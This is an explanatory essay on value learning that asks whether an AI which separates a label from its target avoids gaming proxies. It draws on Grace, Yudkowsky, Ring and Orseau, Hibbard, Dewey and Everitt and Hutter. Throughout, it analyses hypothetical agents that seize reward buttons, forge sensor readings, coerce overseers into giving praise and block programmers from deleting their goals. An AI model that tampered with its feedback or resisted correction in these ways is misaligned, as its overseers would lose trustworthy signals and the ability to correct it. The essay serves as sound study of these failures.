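# Target and Label in Value Learning: Does an AI That Knows the Difference Avoid Gaming Its Proxies?

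## What is the difference between caring about a label and caring about what it indicates?

Value learning is an approach to AI design in which a system learns from evidence what it ought to value, because nobody has managed to write the goal down in full beforehand. Nate Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that this is needed because a machine acts as its program dictates, and a formal specification may fit the programmers' intentions poorly. The evidence usually comes from people, who sort pictures into classes, rate answers, choose between two replies, or press a button that delivers a reward. Any such signal is a *label*. The *target* is the state of the world that the designers want the system to recognise or bring about.

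A label is useful because it correlates with the target, but that correlation can fail. The target produces the label through a chain of events called the *label channel*. Someone looks at a situation, forms a belief about it and types a word, and a machine records the word. Any link in that chain can fail by accident, and a capable AI might also corrupt one on purpose. *Proxy-gaming* means raising the label, or some other indicator, without achieving the target. *Tampering* is proxy-gaming by interfering with the label channel itself, for example by seizing the reward button; older papers often call it wireheading. Value learning is appealing partly because a system that treated labels as mere evidence would seem to have no reason to game its proxies.

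### An owner who says "friendly"

Katja Grace (2015) stated that thought briefly in *Superintelligence 21*, while running an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about advanced AI. The week's question was how value learning differs from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to take the kinds of action that brought more reward. Both methods teach through feedback, so the difference needs some explaining.

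Grace imagines an owner who often calls various actions "friendly". She writes that a reinforcement learner would perhaps care about hearing the word as much as possible, and would gladly use any means to get the owner to say it. A value learner would treat the word as a clue about a hidden thing that it cares about. Tricking the owner into saying "friendly" more often wouldn't help, because it would only make the owner's words a worse clue. Grace adds that the value learner might do things it does not expect the owner to call friendly, if the values it inferred from earlier remarks support them, which may be unwelcome to an owner who wants the final say on every action.

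She compares a *value learner* to someone who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what the friend needs. That person acts on a best guess while trying to find out more. To do the same, a value learner needs a *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing evidence, over what the world might be like and which values might be correct in each possible world. Observations turn the prior into updated probabilities, the *posterior*, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value under the posterior. Dan Dewey had already given a mathematical version, which replaced a sum of rewards with a pool of possible utility functions.

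The "perhaps" in Grace's sentence about the reinforcement learner matters. A later essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects to the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. It argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, so an agent whose thoughts about reward have never been strengthened this way will not make decisions for the sake of reward. Otherwise, the essay argues, a learning algorithm could force its owner to become a drug addict. *Reward button alignment* concludes that an AI built like a brain, with the details set up correctly, would want people to press its reward button, but only after it had experienced a few presses, just as people get hooked on a drug by taking it and not by hearing that it exists. Both essays therefore agree that training history determines whether an agent wants reward. The "reinforcement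 learner" in Grace's example is best read as one possible product of training, an agent whose goal is the label.

Parents and dog owners face a similar ambiguity. Ho and colleagues (2015) asked how people who teach with stickers or scolding expect the learner to interpret them. Standard reinforcement learning models assume that the learner maximises reward, which makes a sticker something good to have. A child could also take the sticker as a sign that she has done the right thing, in which case she would learn nothing from a sticker she stole.

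### The argument in the comments

One commenter on Grace's post did not accept the distinction and doubted that any proposal of this kind would work. The commenter argued that all such proposals rely on training data, which is something like a person shouting "Friendly!" at some things and "Unfriendly!" at others. The AI would then do whatever makes the person most likely to shout "Friendly!", which could include torturing them until they say it.

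A reply contrasted two programs. One detects the sound of a human saying "Friendly!", which programmers in 2015 could more or less write. The other detects situations that an impartial observer would call friendly if someone asked. According to the reply, the sound detector will always end in the torture scenario, while the situation detector could work, although with too little training data it might behave just like the sound detector or make similar mistakes.

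The sceptic saw no distinction here. Shouting is only a way to add items to the training data, and however people label data, a machine cannot tell the label from the ground truth, the fact that the label should record. For example, a machine trained with a reward button might learn to convince its owner to press the button, or it might learn to steal the button and press it itself. Both are valid generalisations of the task "predict which actions will lead to a positive example in the training set", but the owner intended only one.

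The defender then argued that the AI's causal model matters. If the AI thinks the owner says "friendly" because something is a positive example, it will not think that changing the owner's words changes whether the thing is a positive example, but it will if it thinks the owner's behaviour *makes* something a positive example. The sceptic answered that the shout literally does make positive examples, so torturing the supervisor remains a valid generalisation unless the training set includes negative examples of torture and of all the countless other ways to go wrong. The defender replied that the shout makes something a training example without making it an instance of what the designers want the AI to identify. An AI that had this model itself, and cared about something else that shouting often picks out, should not have the problem. The defender concluded that value learning with priors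 should therefore avoid it, "if I understand correctly".

The sceptic's final comment returned to the simplest case, in which a person presses a button to reward a reinforcement learner. A smart learner will figure out that the button causes the reward and try to steal the button. Suppose the AI instead gets no reward and has to predict which actions would have earned one. Predicted and actual rewards should converge on the same function, since that is the whole aim of the learning. An equally smart AI will therefore know that it should have stolen the button the first time, and it will steal it now. The sceptic thought it absurdly optimistic to expect a machine to learn human values and stop there.

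Much of this disagreement comes from the phrase "positive example", which can mean an item that carries a positive label or an item that really is friendly. A shout settles whether the item carries the label, but it is only evidence that the item is friendly. Clearing up the phrase doesn't answer the sceptic's correct point that a learner that gets credit only for matching labels gets no extra credit for making the defender's distinction. The defender's case depends on the AI having a model that makes this distinction, and nobody in the thread explained how an AI would acquire one. But the sceptic didn't show that an AI with such a model would go wrong, because the closing argument assumes a learner that predicts reward, and the defender was describing a different kind of learner.

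Grace's post quotes a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano that uses an idea similar to the impartial observer in the early reply. His imaginary agent Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur's goal is deliberately a label, but that label is the hypothetical rating Hugh would give on reflection, rather than the words Arthur could actually get him to say. Designers can therefore choose goals that lie between the spoken word and friendliness itself.

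### Two models of the same word

The two sides were describing learners with different models of where labels come from. A *correlational model* predicts the label from whatever accompanies it. The owner's label "friendly" tends to accompany a swept floor, a smile, a certain tone of voice, and perhaps a polite question the AI has just asked. The learner estimates P(L | X), the probability of the label L given the accompaniments X, and nothing in the model represents friendliness itself. The learner therefore can't distinguish whether something is friendly from whether the owner will call it friendly. If threats reliably get the owner to say "friendly", the learner treats them as a good predictor, like anything else in X.

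A *causal model* makes the target a separate variable, which causes the label alongside other possible causes. One can draw it as a *causal graph*, a diagram with a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. An arrow runs from "the action is friendly" to "the owner believes it is friendly", and from there to "the owner says so". Other arrows run into the belief and the speech from elsewhere: fear, flattery, habit, a faulty microphone. The learner never observes friendliness directly and has to infer it from its effects, which makes it a *latent variable*. With T for the target, C for the other causes and L for the label, and if T and C are independent of each other, the graph says that

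P(T, C, L) = P(T) × P(C) × P(L | T, C).

Yudkowsky (2001) works through a small numerical model of this kind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design proposal. An AI thinks that some action X is probably friendly, and it believes that its programmers know about friendliness and that what they type reflects what they know. The model covers 100,000 possible worlds.

| | Programmer says "friendly" | Programmer says "unfriendly" | Programmer says nothing | All worlds |
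|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Probability that X is friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% | 90% |

The prior probability that X is friendly is 90%. If the AI reads "X is friendly", it keeps only the worlds in which the programmer types that, and the probability rises to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%. If it reads "X is unfriendly", the probability falls to 0.1%. Silence raises the probability slightly, because the programmers are more likely to remark on unfriendly things than on friendly ones.

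If the AI itself types "X is friendly" on the programmer's keyboard, the words appear in all 100,000 worlds. X is friendly in 90,000 of them, so the probability stays at 90%. The screen shows the same sentence as before, but the sentence is no longer evidence that X is friendly. This is the difference between *observing* a variable and *intervening* on it. Observing the label reveals what its causes produced, while intervening sets the label by hand and cuts the arrows that normally lead into it, so that its value no longer depends on the target. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(T | L) is 99.86% here, while P(T | do(L)) is 90%.

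This matters even if the AI never touches the keyboard. It could frighten the programmer into typing praise. If its model includes fear among the causes of typing, that praise will also barely change its estimate of the target. If the model omits fear, the AI will give the praise as much weight as if it were sincere. The graph therefore needs nodes for the other causes of typing as well as for the target.

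### When acting on a proxy breaks the correlation

People ran into this problem long before anyone trained an AI. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with distinguishing at least four mechanisms behind this "Goodhart's law". In the regressional kind, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the extremal kind, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old correlation does not hold. In the adversarial kind, someone deliberately games the proxy.

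The remaining kind is *causal Goodhart*. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it as the case where the relationship between proxy and goal is non-causal, so intervening on one may fail to affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training, where a network called a *reward model* learns from human judgements to score outputs, and its scores are used to train another model. Suppose that informativeness tends to make answers both longer and better, but length itself does not improve them. The reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

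Someone who picks the longest of a hundred existing answers is still only observing length, and will probably get an informative answer. The correlation between length and information breaks down when the writer can add length without adding information. According to the same paper, causal Goodhart should look much like regressional Goodhart in its own experiments, so disappointing quality alone does not show which mechanism is responsible.

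The graph for the owner's "friendly" is slightly different, since there the target does cause the label. But no arrow runs from the label to the target, which is enough to produce the same failure, because making the owner say "friendly" doesn't make anything friendlier. The learner is also part of the system it observes, a complication that *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) discusses. When an agent's past actions influence the variable it is observing, it needs a causal model to separate the effects of those actions from changes with other causes.

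### Goals as guesses about something outside

A causal model of the label tells an AI what to believe. It still has to have a goal, and the wording of that goal can throw the advantage away. Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways in which an AI able to reflect on itself might write down what it is after, where "Friendliness" is the name of an internal concept, number G0025:

1. achieve the content of concept G0025, whatever that content is;
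2. achieve a particular description, such as "fulfil requests, don't violate volitions";
3. achieve an external thing to which that description is an approximation.

An AI with the first goal can replace the content of G0025 with something easier. It then still meets its goal as worded, but it has substituted the indicator of success for success itself. The second goal prevents this, because changing the description does not satisfy the present one. For the same reason, though, an AI with the second goal will resist repairs. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers want to delete G3 from an AI with goals G1, G2 and G3. The AI predicts that letting them do so would fulfil only two of its three current goals, while stopping them would fulfil all three, so it stops them.

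One possible fix is to add a higher-level goal that the programmer be satisfied with the goal system. In a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote to illustrate the result, the AI offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. The programmer objects that he cared about the things he was satisfied with, not the satisfaction itself. The AI agrees that he is dissatisfied and replies that he won't be after the rewiring.

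Under the third wording, which Yudkowsky calls *external reference semantics*, the AI's goals are hypotheses about Friendliness and can be wrong. What the programmers say counts as information about an external something, and so does the AI's own current description of it. He gives the arithmetic. If an outcome has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the outcome has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of being what the AI is really after. (Strictly, 81% is a minimum, and it assumes that the two chances are independent, since an outcome might also be friendly when the description is wrong.)

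In most choices this uncertainty cancels out because it affects every option equally. It doesn't when an action would cut the AI off from further evidence about Friendliness. Suppose an AI that asks its programmers has a 90% chance of settling on the right description, and one that doesn't ask has a 50% chance. Then asking is valuable whichever description is right, so the AI needs no separate instruction to value correction.

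Yudkowsky was also the first to warn that the design is easy to fake. An AI with several top-level goals, each with a number that certain events raise or lower, looks uncertain about its goal but may equally have fixed goals of varying strength. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he writes. Unless the designers are very careful, the goals will be proxies for whichever signals adjust them, and those signals will be correct by definition. Yudkowsky advocates the approach, but his warning is close to what the sceptic said in 2015.

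### Having the model and getting it

The 2015 thread conflated two questions that need separate treatment. One is whether an AI would avoid gaming its proxies if it had a causal model of its labels and a goal that refers to the target. This is a question about which actions the agent would judge best given that model, including actions that alter what it will later learn.

The other question is how a learner could acquire such a model. In Yudkowsky's design, much of it comes from the programmers, who type in the statement that programmers have accurate knowledge of Friendliness. He admits that this is circular but thinks the circularity is harmless as long as the statement is true. But if the AI has its own reasons to think there is a 0.2% chance that the programmers overstate all their confidences, nothing they say can raise its confidence in their word above 99.8%, because untrustworthy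 programmers would say the same thing.

A network that learns from examples does not start with even that much. Soares lists learning values from labelled data among the open problems. One of Grace's commenters asked why anyone should expect the pool of candidate utility functions to contain an adequate one. A quantity is *identifiable* if the available data and stated assumptions fix it uniquely, and the sceptic's claim is in effect that labels alone never make the target identifiable. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* raises the hopeful possibility that training finds a technique of causal inference by itself inside the black box, but also the possibility that simple causal problems easily confound these methods. An AI that would be immune to forged labels in theory might still be impossible to produce with any known training method. Even if training does produce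 a clean internal distinction between target and label, the agent might still find reasons to tamper.

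## Why would an AI that treats the label as evidence have no reason to fake it?

If an AI already has a causal model of its labels and a goal that refers to the target, however it acquired them, forging a label would gain it nothing, as Grace argued. Around 2011, a few researchers used this idea in mathematical agent designs, while others showed how agents without such a goal would cheat.

### Agents that can edit what they see

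*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives four idealised agents a *delusion box*, which runs input from the world through a program of the agent's choosing before the agent senses it. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that always shows the same picture or the same reward. The box represents any shortcut that lets a machine control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

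The agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an extremely capable agent would do. The four variants differ mainly in what they count as utility.

| Agent | What counts as utility | Does it use the box? |
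|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward number in its observations | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a stated goal | Yes, to produce the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently, since the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

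For the reinforcement-learning agent, let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least p, and leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1 / (2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.865, the threshold is about 88%, and an agent that explores its surroundings can become more certain than that.

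Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows its true environment, and they expect a version that has to learn its environment to behave similarly.

Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't solve the problem here, though it looks like it would. The goal-seeking agent's goal depends only on its observations, so a convincing picture of a finished job counts as much as a finished job. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids this problem, but few people want a machine that only collects knowledge.

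### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for a design that would avoid the box whatever useful goal it had. He started with his own dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged them reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his mental model of the dogs, which he had built partly from observations. Like the box, a film on television would give him false observations, but he would recognise them as make-believe and leave his model of the kitchen unchanged.

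His agent works in the same two steps. It infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, and it then computes utility from the states of that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over z.

Here h is the history, q is the model that best explains it, and z is one possible sequence of hidden states in the model. The agent scores each possible sequence of hidden states and weights the score by how probable that sequence is.

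In a small example from Hibbard, an agent observes something like a switch. The switch keeps its value for three steps out of four, and on the remaining step a coin flip resets it. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next value. It normally sees the switch, but it can also overwrite its own view. If it keeps watching, it guesses right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average score of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. The agent therefore keeps watching, because if it overwrote its view, it would soon lose track of the switch and average only 0.5.

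The agent can work out that the switch and the view are different. When it overwrites the view for a step or two and then stops, the view usually returns to its earlier value, so something other than the view must have stored that value. In Hibbard's other example, the agent never observes the variable that matters and has to infer it from two variables it does observe. The agent avoids the box there too, because using it would make that inference less accurate.

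Both examples require the history to include the agent's own actions. An agent that ignored its actions when computing utility could not take into account that one of them would blind it.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a short formal version of this argument. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the distortion that the agent has applied to its sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, then

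V(a) = Σ P(inner state | a) × u(inner state), summed over inner states.

The agent's utility no longer depends on the distortion, so the agent gains nothing from it directly. But sensors are part of the world, so a utility function that depends on the reward *after* the distortion is also a function of the world's state, and an agent maximising it will tamper. The utility function therefore has to depend on the right part of the world, which is a stricter requirement than caring about the world rather than observations.

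Hibbard argues that an agent that refuses to deceive itself would also not rewrite its utility function to favor self-deception later. It would judge the rewrite by its present utility function, under which the rewrite brings no gain. His proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

Hibbard acknowledges that the design requires someone to describe the goal in terms that will match something in a model the agent has not yet learned. For example, "1 when John Smith is healthy" works only if the agent's model comes to contain John Smith and his health. The model must also be good. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard's evidence is two examples, with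 no proof for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so it loses its reason to keep its observations accurate, although corrupting them still gains it nothing.

### A pool of possible goals

Hibbard's agent starts with a goal that someone wrote down. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, addressed the case where nobody can do that. His designers supply a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is given what has happened so far. In simplified notation, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

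V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)],

where the outer sum runs over possible histories h and the inner sum over utility functions U in the pool. The agent asks what might happen if it takes the action, how good each outcome would be under each candidate goal, and how probable each goal would be given that history.

For example, an owner might value either clean floors or quiet, and the AI starts with even odds. After the AI vacuums, an owner who values clean floors has an 80% chance of saying "friendly", and one who values quiet has a 20% chance. If the owner actually says "friendly", the probability that they value clean floors rises from 50% to 80%. If the AI plays a recording of the owner saying it, the odds stay even, because the AI's history includes its own act of playing the recording. Yudkowsky's AI likewise learned nothing from words it had typed itself.

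The formula includes no separate reward for receiving the label. The discussion *value learners and wireheading* describes Dewey's agent as having a mutable value system with rules for updating it. The label can change the agent's estimate of its goal, but only through those rules.

Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* explains the advantage using a box that issues rewards. If an agent's goal is a high output from the box, it will try to hack the box, even if the box punishes attempts to interfere with it. Suppose instead that the agent runs the expected outcome of each plan through the box before acting. The box as it is now then scores any plan to hack it, and the plan won't score well. *Embedded Agency* says that an advanced reinforcement learner works against one safeguard after another, but that with this change "the problem vanishes". This refers to the problem of seizing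 the reward signal, and the survey lists others that remain.

### Fetching an object or pressing a button

A small calculation shows which part of these designs removes the AI's reason to fake the label. An object in front of an AI has a 0.5 probability of being a target. A labeller gives a positive label to 95% of targets and 10% of non-targets. The AI can either fetch another object, which will be a target with probability 0.9, or press a button that puts a positive label on the object already there.

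A *label-seeker* acts to get a positive label. It gets one with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865 if it fetches, and with certainty if it presses.

A *target-seeker* wants the object to be a target. Fetching gives it 0.9. If it knows that its press causes the label, the label tells it nothing, and pressing leaves the object at 0.5. If it overlooks this, it treats the positive label like any other and applies Bayes' rule:

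P(target | positive) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.475 / 0.525 ≈ 0.905.

| Agent | Value of fetching | Value of pressing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-seeker | 0.865 | 1 | Press |
| Target-seeker that knows its press caused the label | 0.9 | 0.5 | Fetch |
| Target-seeker that overlooks this | 0.9 | 0.905 | Press |

A goal that refers to the target is therefore not enough to prevent faking. An agent that overlooks its own part has the right goal but still presses the button, because it is wrong about where the label came from. To have no reason to press it, the agent also needs to know that its own act explains the label.

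The more trustworthy labels normally are, the more a forged label misleads an agent that forgets it did the forging. If the labeller mistakenly approved only 1% of non-targets, for example, the careless target-seeker would value pressing at 0.99.

The two agents that press the button would look the same to an observer, but they need different treatment. Teaching the careless target-seeker how the button works would stop it from pressing, while teaching the label-seeker would only make it more certain of its choice.

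The informed target-seeker may also have a reason not to press the button. Suppose it can see the honest label before deciding whether to keep the object or fetch another, and the labeller approves only 1% of non-targets. A positive label has probability 0.48 and a negative one 0.52. Keeping the object after a positive label and fetching after a negative one gives 0.48 × 0.99 + 0.52 × 0.9 ≈ 0.943, compared with 0.9 for fetching without looking. Pressing the button first would overwrite the honest label and bring the value back to 0.9. Hibbard's agent watches its switch for the same reason. With the original labeller, the gain from looking first is only 0.0025, so even a slight loss from waiting would outweigh it.

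### Acting on evidence and acting on effects

So far the target-seeker has chosen acts by what they would cause, which philosophers call *causal* choice. An agent could instead choose by how good the world is likely to be *given that* it takes a certain act, which is *evidential* choice. The causal agent uses P(target | do(press)), and the evidential agent uses P(target | press). The evidential rule seems risky here because the danger is that an agent will produce evidence of good results instead of the results themselves.

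In the button example it is safe. The evidential agent conditions on everything it expects to be true, including its own act:

Pressing guarantees a positive label whether or not the target holds, so seeing that label after a press leaves the probability of the target at 0.5. By Bayes' rule, P(target | press, positive) = P(positive | target, press) × P(target | press) / P(positive | press) = 1 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

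The first factor is 1 because the press produces a positive label whatever the object is. The second is 0.5 because this agent's decision to press is not evidence of what the object is. Everitt and Hutter similarly argue that deciding to look inside a fridge should not count as evidence of whether it contains milk, although seeing milk should. In this example, self-deception would be looking inside while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

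Everitt and Hutter also sketch an agent that conditions on its act in a model that includes the distortion of its reward, and maximises the undistorted reward. In their diagram no arrow runs into the act, so conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same answer. They think the agent would probably avoid wireheading, but they worry that designers could rarely specify how each state of the world distorts the reward.

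The evidential and causal answers differ when something influences both the act and the target. Suppose the AI learned about the button from a log of human staff, who pressed it after inspecting an object, and 95% of the logged presses went to real targets. An evidential agent that treats its own press as one more entry in the log will value pressing at 0.95 and press. It may know that the button causes the label, but it mistakenly treats its press as a sign that someone has inspected the object. A causal agent with the right model still values pressing at 0.5. *Embedded Agency* gives an everyday example of the same error, in which someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.

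The evidential agent can correct this by also conditioning on the fact that it has seen nothing. The staff pressed because of what they had seen. When someone presses without looking, the press is no evidence about the object, so the value falls back to 0.5. Conditioning on its own act is therefore enough if the agent's model includes the act among the causes of the label, and if the agent also conditions on whatever both influences its choice and bears on the target.

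An agent that chooses causally must still meet the first requirement. If its causal graph has no arrow from the button to the label, it will take the forged label as evidence of a target, just as the careless target-seeker did. The agent's model matters more here than which of the two rules it uses.

Conditioning also runs into difficulty when an agent knows what it will do. An agent that is certain it won't press gives pressing a probability of 0, so the formula for the value of pressing becomes 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as an unsolved problem for agents that reason about themselves as part of the world. An agent that keeps some uncertainty about its own choice avoids the division by zero, but it still needs sensible estimates for acts it almost never takes.

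### When the designer supplies the causal knowledge

A designer might hope to avoid this by choosing rewards that lead even a label-seeker to do the right thing. Research on *strategic classification* studies a human version of this problem, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a decision rule. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish *improvement*, which raises the quality the rule is supposed to measure, from *gaming*, which changes the rule's decision without changing that quality.

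Their running example is a company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule encourages improvement. If good engineers merely tend to contribute, the rule encourages gaming. The company's records could show the same correlation in either case. Formally, the improvement that a rule f produces is

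I(f) = E[quality after people respond to f] − E[quality before].

The expectation after the response is taken under an intervention, because applicants change their own features to get a favorable decision. Earlier work often assumed that these changes never affect the true outcome. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption and gives a learning algorithm that has to account for both how people respond to the rule and how their responses change the outcome.

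Simply banning indicators that don't cause the quality isn't enough, because some of them still encourage real improvement. In a counterexample from Miller and colleagues, feature X causes quality Y, which causes feature Z, and the rule uses only Z. For instance, X could be practice, Y skill and Z a test score. If raising practice and score together takes less effort than raising the score alone, people will practise and their skill will rise.

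Like the test score, the label in the button example is an effect of the target. A label-seeker gets 1 by pressing and 0.865 by fetching, so a lock that lowers the payoff from pressing by more than 0.135 would lead it to fetch, but its reward would still depend only on the label.

But the designer has to know what to lock. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as *causal discovery*, the task of working out which variables cause which. Anyone with a dependable method for designing such rules could use it, over a series of design problems, to do causal discovery. A designer may still find one good rule by luck, and the result assumes that the effort each change takes is known and that people respond to it at least approximately optimally. With a label-seeking AI, the designer would need to know every feasible way to raise the label without changing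 the object, including ways the AI discovers later. The designer doesn't need to lock the button for a target-seeker that recognises its own influence on the label, because pressing the button leaves it with a worse object than fetching does.

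## When does an AI that treats reward as evidence still tamper with it?

An agent can treat reward purely as evidence about its goal and still forge the reward, if its rule for interpreting that evidence ignores its own influence on the reward. Everitt and Hutter found this problem in 2016 with *value reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns a hidden utility function from the ordinary reward signal. They wanted an agent that was as easy to steer as a reinforcement learner but pursued the goal behind the reward. The simplest version valued actions just as a reward maximiser does, so they added a constraint on what the agent may do.

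### Two sets of beliefs about one reward

In their model the agent takes a single action, a, which leads to a state of the world, s. A *principal*, the person or judge whose utility function u* is the true one, looks at the state and emits an *inner reward* equal to u*(s). The agent never sees this number. It sees only what comes through its sensors, and a *delusion function* d_s describes what the sensors do to the number on the way. The *observed reward* is

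r = d_s(u*(s)).

For a chess-playing agent, the inner reward is the referee's verdict: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Intact sensors pass the verdict on unchanged. If the agent rewires them to always show 1, the delusion function returns 1 even when the referee has recorded a loss.

The agent has two probability distributions, B and C. B describes what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of observing reward r in that state. C describes what the agent ought to want, and starts as a prior C(u) over candidate utility functions. Strictly, the agent should update C on the inner reward, but it can't observe that, so Everitt and Hutter use the observed reward instead. A utility function u remains a candidate if u(s) = r and is ruled out otherwise.

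So B correctly predicts that rewired sensors will show a 1, but C treats that 1 as the referee's honest verdict. The careless target-seeker with the button made the same mistake.

The agent values an action by the utility it expects to assign to the result once it has seen the reward:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s), summed over s, r and u.

That looks like a value learner's formula, since it scores states of the world by a utility function and uses r only to work out which function is right. But suppose the agent has observed r in state s. Every candidate that would have given a different number has dropped out. The survivors may disagree about every other state, but they all score this one at r, so its expected utility is r. The formula collapses to

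V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, summed over s and r,

which is the value function of an agent that maximises observed reward and has no interest in the referee at all.

### Losing at chess on purpose

In a small example from Everitt and Hutter, an agent can steer a game to a neutral position or a lost one, and it can set its sensors however it likes. It considers two goals, both of which score the neutral position at 0. The *winning goal*, which is the true one, scores a lost game at −1, and the *losing goal* scores it at 1. The agent gives the winning goal a probability of 2/3 and the losing goal 1/3.

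Steering to the neutral position is worth 0. Losing without tampering with the sensors is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. But if the agent loses and also sets its sensors to show 1, only the losing goal fits what it sees. The probability of that goal rises from 1/3 to 1, and a lost game is worth 1 under that goal, so the plan is worth 1. The agent therefore chooses to lose and falsify its sensor reading.

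The agent has to lose for this to work. If it forged a reward of 1 in the neutral position, neither candidate goal would fit, and Bayes' rule would divide by zero. The equality with reward maximisation therefore holds only for rewards that some candidate goal allows. The agent can choose its goal by forging evidence, but only from the candidates that the designers supplied.

The problem can also arise without numerical rewards. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an agent infers goals from what people do, and in one form of *apprenticeship learning*, it can ask them what to do. Everitt and Hutter note that either kind of agent could alter its own view of the evidence so that people seem to want something easier.

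### A test the agent's own beliefs can carry out

Their repair is to forbid some actions. An action is *consistency-preserving* if, in every state it might lead to, the two distributions give each possible reward the same probability:

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree whenever the sensors are accurate. The two differ when the agent rigs the sensors. If the agent loses the game and forges the sensor reading, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, because the agent knows what it has done to the sensors. C assigns that reward a probability of only 1/3, which is the probability that the goal is to lose. The action therefore fails the test, and the agent may not take it.

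The theorem that this constraint removes the reason to tamper has a short proof. Take any permitted action and ask what the agent expects to believe about a candidate u after seeing the reward. Weighting each possible posterior by the probability of the reward that would produce it gives

Σ B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u), summed over r.

The constraint allows the swap of C(r | s) for B(r | s), the two copies of C(r | s) cancel, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. On average, then, a permitted action leaves beliefs about the goal where they were, and the value of an action becomes

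V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), summed over s and u.

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation. In the chess example, the neutral position is worth 0 and losing is worth −1/3, so the agent no longer loses on purpose. It can still learn, because a particular reward may change its beliefs a lot even though the average change is zero.

Without the constraint, an agent built around this last formula would either never learn or, if it adopted a new C after each reward, have a different goal at every step and a reason to stop itself from learning. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the difficulty with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich, doesn't know whether its owner is at home or at work, and can find out by accepting a small penalty. The drone's current goal gives both places equal value, so finding out brings no benefit by that goal. To see a benefit, the drone has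 to judge the plan by the goal it will have afterwards. Everitt and Hutter's agent does judge plans by its future beliefs, and the constraint stops it from exploiting them.

They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. There were seven reward levels, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensors stuck at 3. The constrained agent inferred C accurately from B, and under most settings it was permitted to choose only states with honest sensors.

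The experiment checks the algebra more than it tests a realistic machine. The agent could go to any state it chose, and its B came from a correct description of all four sensor conditions. To derive C, it also needed two states that the experimenters had picked and knew to be honest.

### What the constraint lets through

The test compares probabilities, so a distortion that leaves them unchanged will pass. Suppose the chess agent gave its two goals even odds and inverted its sensors to swap 1 and −1. In a lost game each reward would still have a probability of one half, so the action would pass, and the agent would then learn the wrong goal from every correct reward. Everitt and Hutter list this inversion as permitted in their example, but with beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3 it fails their definition, because the inverted sensors show a 1 with probability 2/3 where C assigns 1/3.

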